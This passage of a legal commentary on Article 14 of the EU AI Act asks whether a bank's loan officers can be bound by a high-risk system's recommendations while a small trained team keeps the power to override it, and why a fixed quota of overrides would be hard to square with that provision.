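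Once Article 14 applies, it will be difficult to make every recommendation of a high-risk system binding, even if overrides reduce profit. But the text doesn't seem to require that every loan officer have a veto. A bank could perhaps make recommendations binding on its officers and let a small, well-trained team override the system. A fixed quota of overrides, like the two cuts per vending machine, would be harder to defend if it applied to that team too, because once the team had used up its quota, it could no longer override the system "in any particular situation".
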